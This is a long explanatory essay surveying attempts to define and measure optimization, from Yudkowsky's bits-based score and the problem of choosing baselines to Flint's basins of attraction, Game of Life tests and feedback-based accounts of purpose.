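When Yudkowsky published his measure, the economist Robin Hanson asked how it differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve goals that would otherwise be unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with a raw number of bits. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) raises a related objection, that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

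Armstrong accepted that an idiot king would similarly score higher on optimization than a brilliant peasant, because he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found this kind of result harder to accept and imagined two buttons, one that creates the best possible world by the presser's standards and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the scores are vastly different. The commenter also compares getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. A score that ignores the difference in circumstances misses what makes the desert task hard. Including the circumstances in the baseline requires working out how likely a taco was in each place, which is most of the problem.

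To separate intelligence from power, Yudkowsky proposed dividing the bits by the resources used. Muehlhauser (2012) adopted this ratio because one agent may need much more computing time than another that is equally able to get what it wants. Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that division made little sense, and suggested a production function, an economist's formula for how output depends on inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that dividing was "very naive". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second mind is probably better designed. He thought he might have to settle for comparing minds that use the same resources, without giving each a number. He also had doubts about production functions, because they take as given what counts as output, and he wanted to compare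 systems with different goals and to discover a system's goals by observation.

Dividing the bits by the resources used would not exclude the stone, and might even rank it highly. The stone uses no fuel and does no calculations, so if those are the resources that count, it achieves its 0.8 bits without using any. A production function would not separate minds from watermills either, because it would describe both equally well.

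Very simple mechanisms can also score extremely high. In the discussion beneath *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a commenter asks about two programs that each print ten million ones and zeros. The first must make all the digits the same. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second must print a music file that sounds good. Far more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits, yet most people would find this task much harder. A jammed switch can complete the first task without any program. Its position is the same each of the ten million times someone checks it, which scores 9,999,999 bits if the baseline is a series of coin flips.

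Yudkowsky replied that the repeated-digit task looks easy because a person sees at once that a short program will solve it. Someone who could only try sequences at random, and learn whether each had succeeded, would find it harder than the music. He wanted to keep optimization separate from impressiveness, which depends on how easily a particular mind finds a solution. He defended the score as a measure of how small a target something hits, but conceded that it doesn't show how the thing hit the target, so a jammed switch and a composer can both score in the millions.

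### Agents and objects with the same score

Every measure in this section computes a number from the baseline distribution, the distribution with the thing present, and a goal. The heater and the stone have matching probabilities, and their goals also match if we rank "warm" above "cold" and "left" above "right". Any measure that uses only these inputs must therefore give both the same score. Yudkowsky's measure gives 0.8 bits for both, and Garrabrant's gives 0.32 for both. A person who steered leaves to the left 80% of the time would get the same scores. We can't distinguish an agent from an object by scoring outcomes alone, because an object can always produce the same probabilities.

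Altair can accept this, since he wants a theory of optimization in general and treats agents as a special case. In a reply under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he compares the score to length. We can measure how long an object is, but we wouldn't define an object as something that has length. He defines optimization as a system's state moving up a ranking, and uses Yudkowsky's score only to measure how much optimization has happened.

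The argument depends on comparing outcomes in a single set of circumstances. A heater with a thermostat runs for longer if someone opens a window, but the stone stays where it is if someone moves the leaves to the far right of the stream. If the description of outcomes included these cases, the heater and the stone might score differently. An observer would have to change the conditions and watch what each thing does to get that information.

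## More likely than what: choosing the comparison case

Yudkowsky's score and Garrabrant's both depend on a baseline distribution that someone has to choose. This was easy for the stone, since we can picture the stream without it. Other objects have several plausible baselines, and the choice can determine whether the object seems to do anything. We could compare the actual world with one where the object is missing, where something random replaces it, or where a typical object of the same kind does. We could also ignore the object and spread probability over every outcome that seems possible.

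### Several answers for one bottle cap

Suppose someone knocks over a full bottle of water. For illustration, say that the water stays in with probability 0.99 if the cap is on, 0.01 if there is no cap, and 0.5 if a random object of about the right size is stuck in the neck. The gain from the cap, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of the ratio between the probability with the cap and the probability in the comparison case. Against no cap, it is

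log₂ (0.99/0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits.

| Comparison case | Chance that all the water stays in | Gain from the cap |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |
| A random object in the neck | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Another sound cap | 0.99 | 0 bits |
| Two equally likely outcomes, "in" and "out" | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Eleven equally likely water levels, from empty to full | 0.09 | 3.4 bits |

These descriptions are still ambiguous. A random object might be something from a kitchen drawer or the cap's own plastic, randomly rearranged. Most such arrangements would be dust, which holds water no better than an open neck. "No cap" also has more than one meaning. If the cap vanishes just before the fall, the water spills. But if the bottle never had a cap, its owner would probably have kept it somewhere safer, and the water might have stayed in. When we imagine removing an object, we therefore have to decide how much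 of the rest of the world may change too.

*Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) allows the baseline to be either a world where nobody optimizes or the state of affairs beforehand. The second baseline works for things that bring about a change but not for things that prevent one. All the water was in the bottle before the fall, so the cap would score slightly below zero. A thermostat that keeps a warm room warm would get no credit either.

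Treating all outcomes as equally likely has a different weakness. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* jokingly imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in various ways, with the first ranked highest. With equal probabilities, anything counts as an extremely strong optimizer, because the laws of physics always hold. The commenter concluded that a measure has to consider what would have happened anyway.

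*Measuring Optimization Power* uses more than one baseline: a random selection from the space of outcomes, and the probabilities "in the absence of optimization". The LessWrong wiki's summary of the essay uses the probability of the result without the process. The cap could get 1 bit if the baseline is a random selection and 6.6 bits if it is an absent cap. Yudkowsky adds that people judging a solution usually assume a base level of intelligence, so they give little credit for one that is obvious to a human, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. He thinks this is one reason people used to say that AI had made no progress. Programs did far better than random noise, but they looked worse than stupid to human observers because they did worse than the obvious human solution.

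If we compare a thing with a typical member of its kind, neither an ordinary cap nor an ordinary chess program counts as an optimizer, because neither gains anything over the typical one. Most people want that result for the cap, but not for the chess program. A cap that holds water with probability 0.995 gains about 0.007 bits over the usual kind, so it would be more of an optimizer than a chess program of average strength. We can use this baseline to find out which caps or programs are better than their rivals, but not whether caps or chess programs in general are optimizers.

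### The cap, the liver and the Go player

Filan's two counterexamples apply when the comparison case is one where the thing is missing or does something random. The first is a bottle cap, which meets the definition because the water in the bottle would probably evaporate or spill if the cap were missing, loose or full of holes. Filan objects that the cap is just a rigid object.

Filan doesn't find the bottle cap example very compelling on its own, because a defender of Yudkowsky can reply that Yudkowsky also requires that no simpler description be adequate. "A rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler than a description involving a goal. Filan is uneasy about that reply because he thinks a program that plays badly in complicated ways should still count as an optimizer, even if its bad play is easy to predict from its code.

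The example of the liver and the bank balance is harder to answer. The balance is much higher than it would be under either baseline, and the liver is too complicated to dismiss as a rigid object of a certain shape. Comparing the liver with another healthy one would remove the problem, since a transplant wouldn't make its owner richer, but it would bring back the problem with average chess programs.

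In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan gives the opposite kind of case, an optimizer that the definition excludes. The standby chess program described earlier is a mild version, since it is only as strong as the program it would replace. Filan's standby is stronger. In his example, Filan is playing Go, imagining what would happen after various moves and choosing those that make him more likely to win. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan dies, vanishes or starts to play really badly, Shin will take over his side and play it better.

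Suppose Filan has a 60% chance of winning and Shin would have a 99% chance. Removing Filan then raises his side's chance of winning, and his gain over the baseline is

log₂ (0.60/0.99) ≈ −0.7 bits.

Scrambling Filan at random has the same effect, because that also brings in Shin. This would mean that Filan is optimizing to lose, which is absurd. He suggests that the definition in *The ground of optimization*, which doesn't involve removing anything, gives the right answer here, though perhaps only when his opponent is weaker than he is.

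We could fix the baseline by removing Shin as well as Filan. Random moves would then almost certainly lose, so Filan's gain would be large. But we have to leave Filan's opponent, the board and the rules in place, and we know to treat Shin differently from them only because we know what he is there to do. An observer who saw two people near one side of a board would have no obvious reason to remove both.

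A commenter on Filan's post doubted that the case succeeds. Failing to hand over to Shin would be a shortcoming if Filan's only goal were for his side to win, but he may be pursuing his goal very well if it is to win by himself or to have fun. The commenter would allow only goals that are simple to describe, so that this approach can't fit a goal to every behavior. He took this idea from the researcher Vanessa Kosoy.

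But Filan doesn't know that Shin is there, and the commenter conceded that mistakes like this are hard to handle. He imagined a woman who has spent her life in a room with a single button. People outside have given her a lot of convincing evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it regularly. Fewer paintings survive than in a world without her, so a naive observer would conclude that she wants to destroy them.

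To identify her goal correctly, the observer could average over all the worlds the woman might have been in, since the button would create paintings in most worlds where she had so much evidence. But that average needs a prior probability for each world. If the observer uses the same prior for everybody, anyone with a different prior will look foolish. Using the woman's own prior would require someone to extract it from her brain and translate it into terms the observer understands, which is a large unsolved problem.

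### Forgetting the agent but keeping the world

Deciding what to do about Shin is part of a more general difficulty, which Demski raises in *Meaning and Agency* (2023) using an example from Yudkowsky. A visitor to a distant city gets a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. The visitor can't predict the friend's turns, but can predict that they will reach the airport. To measure how well the friend is steering, we could ask how likely the car would be to arrive as quickly if it turned at random at each junction.

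The visitor's own beliefs don't supply this baseline. Suppose the visitor thinks they have a 0.95 probability of arriving on time, whatever turns the friend takes, because the friend knows the way. With that as the baseline, arriving on time counts as only 0.07 bits. If the baseline is instead random turns, which would succeed once in a thousand trips, arriving on time counts as about 10 bits. To get the larger number, the visitor has to ignore the fact that the friend knows the way but still use what they know about the streets, the car and the location of the airport.

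Demski suspects that any written procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector", because we would have to identify the agent before we could selectively forget it. We could then use the measure to check agents we had already found, but not to find them.

This charge has less force when the question is about a particular object. Anyone who asks whether a bottle cap is an optimizer has already specified the object. We could also remove the parts of a system one at a time and see which removals matter, without knowing in advance which part is the agent, but this would pick out the liver as well as the brain. In the Go game, we know whom to remove but still need to decide what Shin would do.

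A commenter on the essay said that forgetting an agent did not seem so strange. Someone who climbs a hill expecting a forest and instead sees a grid of suburban houses realizes at once that the view isn't random. Here the baseline is what the climber expected a moment earlier, so there is nothing to forget. To judge a competent friend, the commenter imagines what a typical person would do in the friend's place. Demski agreed that people make such comparisons, but doubted that anyone could turn them into satisfying mathematics without a separate way to detect agents.

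The commenter also proposed comparing a system's actual path with the average over every path it could have taken. The average includes the path with the agent at work, but that path has little effect on it if most of the others do much worse. This method doesn't require removing anything, but someone has to decide how much weight each path gets. The commenter accepted this, reasoning that optimization only means something relative to some other expectation.

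Demski's own proposal uses the observer's honest beliefs as the baseline, with nothing forgotten. It rests on a relation that he calls endorsement. One person's probabilities *P*₁ endorse another's, *P*₂, on a question *X* if

*P*₁(*X* | *P*₂(*X*) = *p*) = *p*.

In words, the first person would adopt the second person's probability on learning it. Suppose two people think a coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, and then one of them looks at it. The other will now endorse whatever the one who looked believes about the coin. Demski extends the idea to choices. An observer regards something as an agent with a certain goal if the observer, on learning what it chose, would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. The visitor treats the friend this way. On learning that the friend would turn left at the next junction, a visitor in a hurry to reach the airport would want to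 turn left too.

The proposal handles the car well, but its implications for simple objects are less clear. A cap that never comes off seems to pass the test, since anyone who wanted to keep the water in would also leave the cap on.

It may also exclude too much. A commenter pointed out that children are clearly agents, although an adult can do most things better and so wouldn't copy their choices. Demski answered that children often surprise him in pursuit of their own goals. He would also look for weaker agents from "smaller" perspectives, those of observers with less time, memory or data. Another comment suggested restricting the adult's options. A child may struggle to pick up an object, but an adult who had to choose the timing of every nerve signal would do worse. Each of these repairs depends on picking a weaker observer, so the problem of choosing a baseline becomes the problem of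 choosing an observer.

### How narrow is a narrow target?

Using a prior over all outcomes avoids having to remove anything. An optimizer is then something that reliably hits a narrow target, and we only need to measure how narrow the target is. But Herrmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* that a set of possible states has no size until somebody chooses a way to measure it.

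Suppose a bead can come to rest anywhere on a straight wire, at a position *x* between 0 and 1, and the target is the first hundredth of the wire. If probability is spread evenly over the wire, the target has a probability of 0.01, so hitting it is worth 6.6 bits. Now describe each position by its tenth root,

*y* = *x*^(1/10),

which also runs from 0 to 1. The end of the target, at *x* = 0.01, becomes *y* ≈ 0.63, so the target covers the first 63% of the new scale. If probability is spread evenly over that scale, hitting the target is worth

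log₂ (1/0.63) ≈ 0.7 bits.

The bead, the wire and the target haven't changed. Relabeling the positions doesn't change the score by itself, since someone who carried the old probabilities over to the new scale would still get 6.6 bits. The score changes because probability spread evenly over one scale is uneven on the other.

Even with ordinary quantities, the number of bits a target is worth depends on which quantity we assume is evenly distributed. Suppose a nozzle produces droplets with a radius of up to one millimeter, and the target is a radius below a tenth of a millimeter. Radius and volume are both sensible ways to describe a droplet. If droplets are spread evenly over radius, the target has a probability of one tenth and is worth 3.3 bits. If they are spread evenly over volume, it has a probability of one thousandth and is worth 10 bits.

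Changing the scale can even reverse a comparison between goals. On the original scale of the wire, hitting the first hundredth is worth 6.6 bits and hitting the last tenth is worth 3.3. On the tenth-root scale, the last tenth of the wire shrinks to about 1% of the range and is worth 6.6 bits, while the first hundredth is worth 0.7. So the choice of scale can determine which of two systems counts as the stronger optimizer.

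Herrmann and colleagues also found a puzzle with the obvious remedy, which is to use probabilities that somebody actually holds. An observer who believes that a strong optimizer is at work expects it to hit its target, so for that observer the target is probable and therefore not narrow. If a definition requires a narrow target, an observer who learns that a system is an optimizing system would have to conclude that it is not one.

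One of several solutions readers suggested was to measure entropy, because an observer learns little from seeing the final state a strong optimizer produces. This works for a finite list of outcomes, but for continuous quantities such as the bead's position, the usual generalization of entropy can be negative and changes with the units of measurement. Relative entropy avoids both problems but requires an underlying measure, which is what we were trying to find.

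Another suggestion was to ask how likely the target would be with no agent present, or with an agent that acted at random. Herrmann and colleagues replied that this probability can be hard to specify in a principled way. It is easier when the observer is unsure whether there is an agent, because the observer already has a probability for the target assuming there is none. The climber on the hill was unsure in this way, but someone studying a known chess program is not.

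They accept a definition under which the answer depends on the observer's uncertainty, because they want to know when it helps an observer to think of a system as pursuing a goal. In their view, only one course of events will happen, and the other possibilities exist only in somebody's model of the world.

### Running the comparison as an experiment

Others found this dependence on the observer more troubling. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that if optimization means surprising success, an optimization algorithm you wrote yourself wouldn't count as one, because you would know where it would end up. Under that definition, someone who knew everything would find no optimizers at all.

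A reply used the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its builder gives the room only a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room. The score comes from the builder's beliefs about the room without the robot, and it would be the same even if the builder understood the robot's workings completely. A builder who was more certain that the room would stay untidy would give the robot a higher score.

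Critics objected that a room without the robot still exists only in the builder's mind. The reply was that we can set up a real one. We record what happens in a messy room with the robot, then set the room up the same way and record what happens without it. After enough trials, the baseline is a frequency that anyone can check. This also solves the problem of the bead on the wire, provided that we can build the wire without the device under test. The fraction of trials in which the bead stops in the first hundredth doesn't depend on the scale we use to describe its position.

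In another reply, a commenter looked for a quantity that needs no comparison case. The Kolmogorov complexity of a state is the length of the shortest program that fully describes it. An ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, and the commenter suggested that a system is being optimized when its complexity falls. The mathematics was unfinished. The idea would count a freezing pond as optimization, and it has trouble with a painter at work, because painting a portrait on a blank canvas raises the canvas's complexity.

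An experiment is the better answer to the worry about imaginary worlds, but the experimenter still has to decide what to put in the comparison room. Medical researchers likewise choose whether to test a drug against no treatment, a placebo or the best existing drug, and a drug can beat no treatment without beating the best existing drug. A careful experiment also doesn't stop the bottle cap from counting as an optimizer. If an open bottle kept its water in one fall out of 2,048, a cap that never failed would score 11 bits, the same as the robot.

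## Reaching the same target from many starting points

A tidying robot and a bottle cap can both score 11 bits, but they respond differently to interference. If a visitor drops a book on the floor, the robot picks it up. If the visitor pours out some of the water, the cap doesn't replace it. Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, based his definition of optimization on this kind of difference in his 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*. He mainly asks whether a process still reaches the same state after a disturbance, whereas Yudkowsky asks how improbable the final state was.

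Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a set of target states from any state in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations (disturbances while it is running). Vanessa Kosoy noted in a review that the perturbation condition follows from the rest, because a disturbed system that is still in its basin still moves toward the target. The system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on, so applying the definition doesn't involve imagining the world without the robot. We still have to choose which variables describe a state and which states make up the target.

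### A program that recovers

Flint's main example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by looking for the number *x* that makes (*x*² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly moves a short way downhill. The slope of the function is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and each new estimate is

*x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

At *x* = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates rise until they settle at about 1.41421. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimates fall back to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone overwrote a variable they were using.

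Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can store, but the basin for his code is much smaller. Positive starting estimates up to about 15.8 lead to the right answer. Starting from −1, the program reaches −1.41421, the negative square root of 2. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops there. From 30, the steps are so large that the next two estimates are −77.76 and about 1,800, and the program never converges. The example still works, and Flint himself stresses that every basin has an edge and says that a system dies when it crosses that edge.

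Flint sees the same structure in a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house in the blueprint. He can therefore describe an algorithm and a building project in the same terms.

However, a commenter on the essay pointed out that some optimization algorithms have no running estimate to disturb. For example, a program can find the lowest point of *x*² − 6*x* by setting the slope, 2*x* − 6, to zero and solving for *x* = 3. If someone changes the 3 to a 5 just before the program prints it, the program prints 5. We could treat the possible starting contents of the computer's memory as the basin, but the program still wouldn't recover from a change to its answer. It seems odd to say the program isn't optimizing just because it gets the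 answer directly.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness is one of three respects in which Flint compares optimizing systems. It is the range of disturbances, in kind and in size, that a system can undergo and still reach its target. A self-driving car can reach its destination after someone moves it to another street, but not after someone scrambles the memory that holds its code.

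Duality is how well we can separate the part of a system that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. A robot that moves a vase is easy to separate from the vase. It can still do its task if we move the vase, but cutting one of its wires may stop it. A commenter pointed out that such fragility isn't a reliable sign of an optimizer, because a well-built AI system could lose a server and keep working. Flint agreed that duality is a poor test for whether a system contains something like an AI.

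A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but a microscopic change generally won't make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree is an intermediate case, since giving it leaves of another shape would mean editing the DNA in all its cells at once. A thermostat is easy to retarget by turning its dial or making its sensor read too low. Retargetability therefore distinguishes the thermostat from the ball, but Flint uses it to describe optimizing systems, not to define them.

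### Which systems pass

To test the bottle cap, Flint treats each arrangement of the water molecules as a state. The target and the basin are both the set of arrangements with all the water inside the bottle. The definition requires the target to be smaller than the basin, so the capped bottle does not meet it. The bottle is like a rock on a beach, whose atoms stay together but did not gather there from all over the beach.

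A commenter objected that Flint had chosen a basin equal to the target. We could instead start with a basin that includes every arrangement of the water, inside and outside the bottle. With an ordinary cap, water outside stays outside, so the bottle still doesn't count as an optimizer. With a special cap that let water molecules in but not out, a bottle in a sealed room would eventually collect all the water, so it would count. This is a better reason to exclude the ordinary cap, because it depends on what the water does.

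Another commenter thought that requiring a larger basin excluded too much. A very capable AI system might have the goal of keeping a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, but no goal for the set once someone has disturbed it. Its target and basin would coincide, just as the cap's do. We could reply that the system turns intruders away, which moves the room from a state with an intruder near the board to one without. But a cap also turns back water on its way out, so we would need a reason to treat the two cases differently.

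According to Flint, billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A reader who posts as Chantiel proposed "every ball is stationary" as the target instead, and Flint conceded that the table is an optimizing system in that sense. Another commenter imagined a table without friction, on which the balls keep bouncing until each one falls into a pocket. If we treat friction as an outside perturbation, the commenter argued, an ordinary table also tends toward having every ball in a pocket, though it may never get there. The commenter admitted that some balls might settle into a repeating pattern that misses the pockets. Even so, whether the table counts as an optimizing system depends on whether we treat friction as part of the system or as a perturbation.

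A satellite fails the test because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back to the old one. An ideal orbit doesn't draw in nearby paths, so it isn't a limit cycle (a loop of states that a system settles into), although Flint lists a satellite as an example of one elsewhere in his essay. The result also depends on the target. Drag from the thin upper air eventually brings a low satellite down, so it passes if the target is wreckage on the ground. A satellite with thrusters that correct its course passes when the target is its original orbit.

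The ball in the valley passes this test easily, because it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the sides, even if someone moves it on the way. Flint considers it a weak case, since a low barrier would stop it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. But the robot also adds new weaknesses, since a change to one memory cell could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill.

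A tree meets Flint's definition because it grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, and may even sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down. Its final shape may be different, but the target includes many shapes. Flint finds no separate part of the tree that does the optimizing. Natural selection explains how the seed came to exist but doesn't make this particular tree grow, and the DNA does nothing without the cells around it.

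Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that does the optimizing. In his view, a person trying to make money forms an optimizing system together with the surrounding economy, and the liver is a necessary part of that system. He compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Filan replied that the liver clearly is an optimizer, since it keeps conditions in the body stable, but that it doesn't optimize its owner's income.

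Flint's definition avoids Filan's counterexample, but it applies to whole systems, and Filan wants to know whether a particular program, which is only part of a system, optimizes. One commenter suggested that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment creates an optimizing system for that task. This would let us ask about parts again, but a liver would then count as solving the task of making money, because adding a working one to a person who lacks one creates a system that makes money. The commenter noticed a similar problem with accounting software, which helps to produce correct accounts only when someone uses it, and suggested that requiring the system to keep working when the person's behavior changes might fix this.

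Among the other test cases, a heated room with a thermostat passes because it returns to the set temperature after someone briefly opens a window. A chess program, taken together with its board and a weak opponent, also passes because it will usually still win if someone moves one of its pieces to a worse square. The stone fails when the target is a leaf on the left, because it does not steer the leaf back if someone pushes it to the right farther downstream. But the stone also causes sand to settle behind it, and the current rebuilds this sandbank if someone flattens it. The stone and the stream therefore form an optimizing system when the sandbank is the target.

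### Rotting leaves, blunt knives and entropy

Chantiel argued that the definition would include almost anything that changes with age. Leaves rot into soil from nearly any starting condition, people become wrinkled, and a hot rock cools to the temperature of the air. Flint answered that these targets are not small. There are vastly more ways to arrange the atoms of a leaf as soil than as a leaf, so the target takes up almost all of the available states. In his essay, he excludes the universe as a whole, or treats it as an extremely weak optimizing system, for the same reason. The universe is heading toward a uniform gas, and nearly all of its possible states are close to that.

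Chantiel then added a leaf turning yellow in the sun, a knife that gets blunter with use and a spaceship leaving Earth. Flint's answer probably covers the knife, since far more arrangements of its steel have a blunt edge than a sharp one. But the same way of counting also threatens the systems he wants to include. When a one-kilogram ball rolls down one meter and stops, about 9.8 joules of energy become heat. At room temperature, this raises the entropy of the surroundings by about 3 × 10²¹ bits. If we divide the valley into a hundred possible positions, knowing that the ball is at the bottom removes only

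log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

So the ball and its surroundings together have far more possible arrangements afterwards than before.

The tree example has a similar problem. Flint observes that full-grown trees are a tiny fraction of all the ways to arrange the same atoms, but his definition compares the target with the basin, which contains only living trees and seeds. Suppose, for simplicity, that a full-grown tree has 20 branches and each branch can point in any of 10 directions. There are then 10²⁰ full-grown trees and only about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ trees with fewer branches. Full-grown trees therefore make up about 90% of the basin, much as disordered states make up most of the possible states of the universe.

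We can avoid this by describing the tree only by its height. If the possible heights are 1 to 20 meters and the target is 20, the target is one twentieth of the basin. But we could also describe the leaf only by its color and the knife only by its sharpness, and then they would pass too. Counting every arrangement of atoms threatens to exclude the tree along with the knife, so Flint's reply to Chantiel works only if we count arrangements of atoms for the knife and something coarser for the tree.

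Another commenter asked how much smaller the target has to be. If a system has 1,024 possible states and the target contains 1,023 of them, the target is smaller, but only by about 0.001 bits. The ratio of the two sizes would measure the degree of optimization, but it would depend on how we measure size, as with the bead on the wire. It would also share the flaw Tyler found in Yudkowsky's measure, because a program that keeps setting a variable to zero would score higher if the variable had more digits.

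Even a system that reaches a small target will not stay there forever. If we sealed Flint's tree in a chamber, its energy source would run out, the tree would die and decay, and its materials would spread out as a gas. Flint doesn't consider this a serious objection, since we say a thermostat keeps a house warm without adding that both will one day fall apart. He suggests either assuming an outside source of power or requiring the system to approach its target only up to some time *T*.

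The ergodic systems discussed earlier show why a time limit matters. Over a long enough period, such a system spends a share of its time in each set of states equal to that set's share of all the states. If ten gas molecules move independently around a box, all ten are in the left half in 1/1,024 of the possible arrangements, so in the long run they are all there 1/1,024 of the time. They keep entering and leaving this small set, and no ergodic system can stay in a small target permanently. With a time limit, we can call a growing tree an optimizing system for a century, but we can also call a leaf one for the week in which it turns yellow. An outside source of power doesn't distinguish the tree from the leaf either, because both receive sunlight.

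### Testing the definition in the Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Krakovna and Kumar apply Flint's ideas to a world with much simpler laws. Conway's Game of Life takes place on an infinite grid whose cells are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Different boards can turn into the same board, so a large set of exact states can shrink into a small one, which classical physics doesn't allow in a closed system.

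Krakovna and Kumar match some of Flint's examples to patterns on the grid. A block, a square of four live cells, stays as it is, like the bottle cap. A glider travels diagonally and, like a satellite, doesn't return to its old path after something diverts it. An eater can absorb a glider that hits it in the right way and then return to its own shape, so they compare it to the ball in the valley. They count the eater as an optimizing system, but not the block or the glider.

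Their definition of robustness places a pattern *p* in a context *c*, which is the rest of the board. The pattern is robust for a set of target boards *P*, within a set of contexts *C*, if

for every *c* in *C*, the board that combines *p* and *c* eventually reaches a board in *P*.

Disturbances are part of the context, which might, for example, contain a glider that will hit the pattern after a hundred steps. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts in which the pattern reaches the target. Krakovna and Kumar regard a system as more like an optimizer if *C* is larger and *P* is smaller, but they leave "size" undefined. They considered counting the boards in a set, counting live cells and measuring the length of the shortest description, but found no clearly correct choice.

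The exact rules also let us check the analogies. A commenter noted that a block recovers from losing any one of its cells. The three remaining cells each have two live neighbors, so they survive, and the missing cell has three, so it comes back to life. But an extra live cell next to the block can destroy it. So the block has a small basin of its own, even though it stands for the bottle cap.

Krakovna and Kumar originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because a stray cell or an isolated pair of cells dies at the next step and leaves the board empty again. They withdrew the example after realizing that every finite pattern passes the same test. For example, stray cells far from a block also die, leaving the block alone on the board. A capped bottle passes similarly if the target is no liquid water outside it, since drops spilled on the table will evaporate.

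One commenter was willing to accept this result. In a universe where two distant planets are about to collide, the whole universe tends toward the collision whatever people on Earth are doing. The commenter proposed treating the planets and the Earth as independent systems when neither can affect the other in time. On the board, this would separate the block from the stray cells that die on their own. But it requires working out which parts of a system contribute to the result, and Flint had hoped to avoid such divisions.

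Krakovna and Kumar also suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. For example, a computer built out of Life patterns can produce different results when someone changes its input, but a stray glider might also change the input and send the computer toward a different target.

### Is the ball an acceptable cost?

In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a set of states that draws in nearby states, and Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to it. The bottom of the valley is an attractor for the ball, so he cannot easily exclude the ball without giving up the idea behind his definition. Dovetail's researchers also count such systems as optimizers, but they say in *Defining optimization* that the more interesting optimizers are agents.

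Including the ball seems acceptable in itself, since intuition about it isn't firm and Flint can say that it is far less robust than a ball with a robot to help it. But the definition also includes blunt knives, yellowing leaves and the sandbank behind the stone for the same reason. Someone who wants a general theory of how systems settle into a few states can accept all of these as weak examples. The definition is too broad for deciding whether a trained program is pursuing a goal, and it applies to the whole system rather than to the program.

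The requirement separates a thermostat from a heater that runs at a fixed power and happens to produce the same temperatures on an ordinary night. Scoring the outcomes alone could not do this. The requirement doesn't separate the thermostat from the ball, however, since both return to their targets after a disturbance. Any important difference between those two is in how they return. The thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off, while the ball rolls down the slope.

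## Feedback: acting on information about the current state

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed defining purpose by negative feedback. A system has negative feedback if it registers how far it is from a goal and acts to reduce the gap. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does this, and so does someone lifting a glass of water. Patients with damage to the cerebellum swing the glass too far one way and then too far the other, which the three researchers attributed to faulty feedback.

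A clock has no purpose in this sense, even though somebody built it for one, because its hands don't move toward any particular final position. A snake's strike at a frog is harder to classify, because the snake has to see the frog before striking, but the strike is too quick to correct. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow required only that signals from the goal guide the behavior at some time, so the strike counts as purposeful.

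The definition gives good answers for several of the test cases. A thermostat has negative feedback, while a stone and a bottle cap don't register anything. The liver releases sugar when blood sugar falls, but it doesn't respond when the person's bank balance falls. If a poor person ate less, the liver would respond to that, but it would respond the same way if a rich person fasted. Feedback therefore explains why the liver regulates blood sugar and not income, which comparing what happens with and without a liver could not do.

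The ball in the valley is a harder case. Suppose the ball is rolling through thick oil and covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the bottom each second. A heater whose power is proportional to the shortfall in temperature might close a tenth of the remaining gap each minute. Apart from the units, the same equation describes both, and in both the correction is larger when the gap is larger. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could exclude the ball because they also required a purposeful object to supply the energy for its behavior, but this distinguishes the ball from the heater by its source of energy rather than by feedback.

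### Goals that are missing, and goals nobody intended

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further problems in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). One is that the goal may not exist. A cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. Its behavior seems purposeful, yet there is no mouse to send it signals. Someone who searches for the fountain of youth is in the same position.

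A defender of feedback might reply with the example of a thermostat. Nothing in a cold house is at 20 degrees and able to send a signal, so the thermostat compares a reading of the current temperature with a stored setting. The cat may likewise compare what it sees with something stored in its brain. This answers the objection, but the defender must then explain what makes the stored thing stand for a mouse, which is much harder than explaining what makes a dial's position stand for a temperature.

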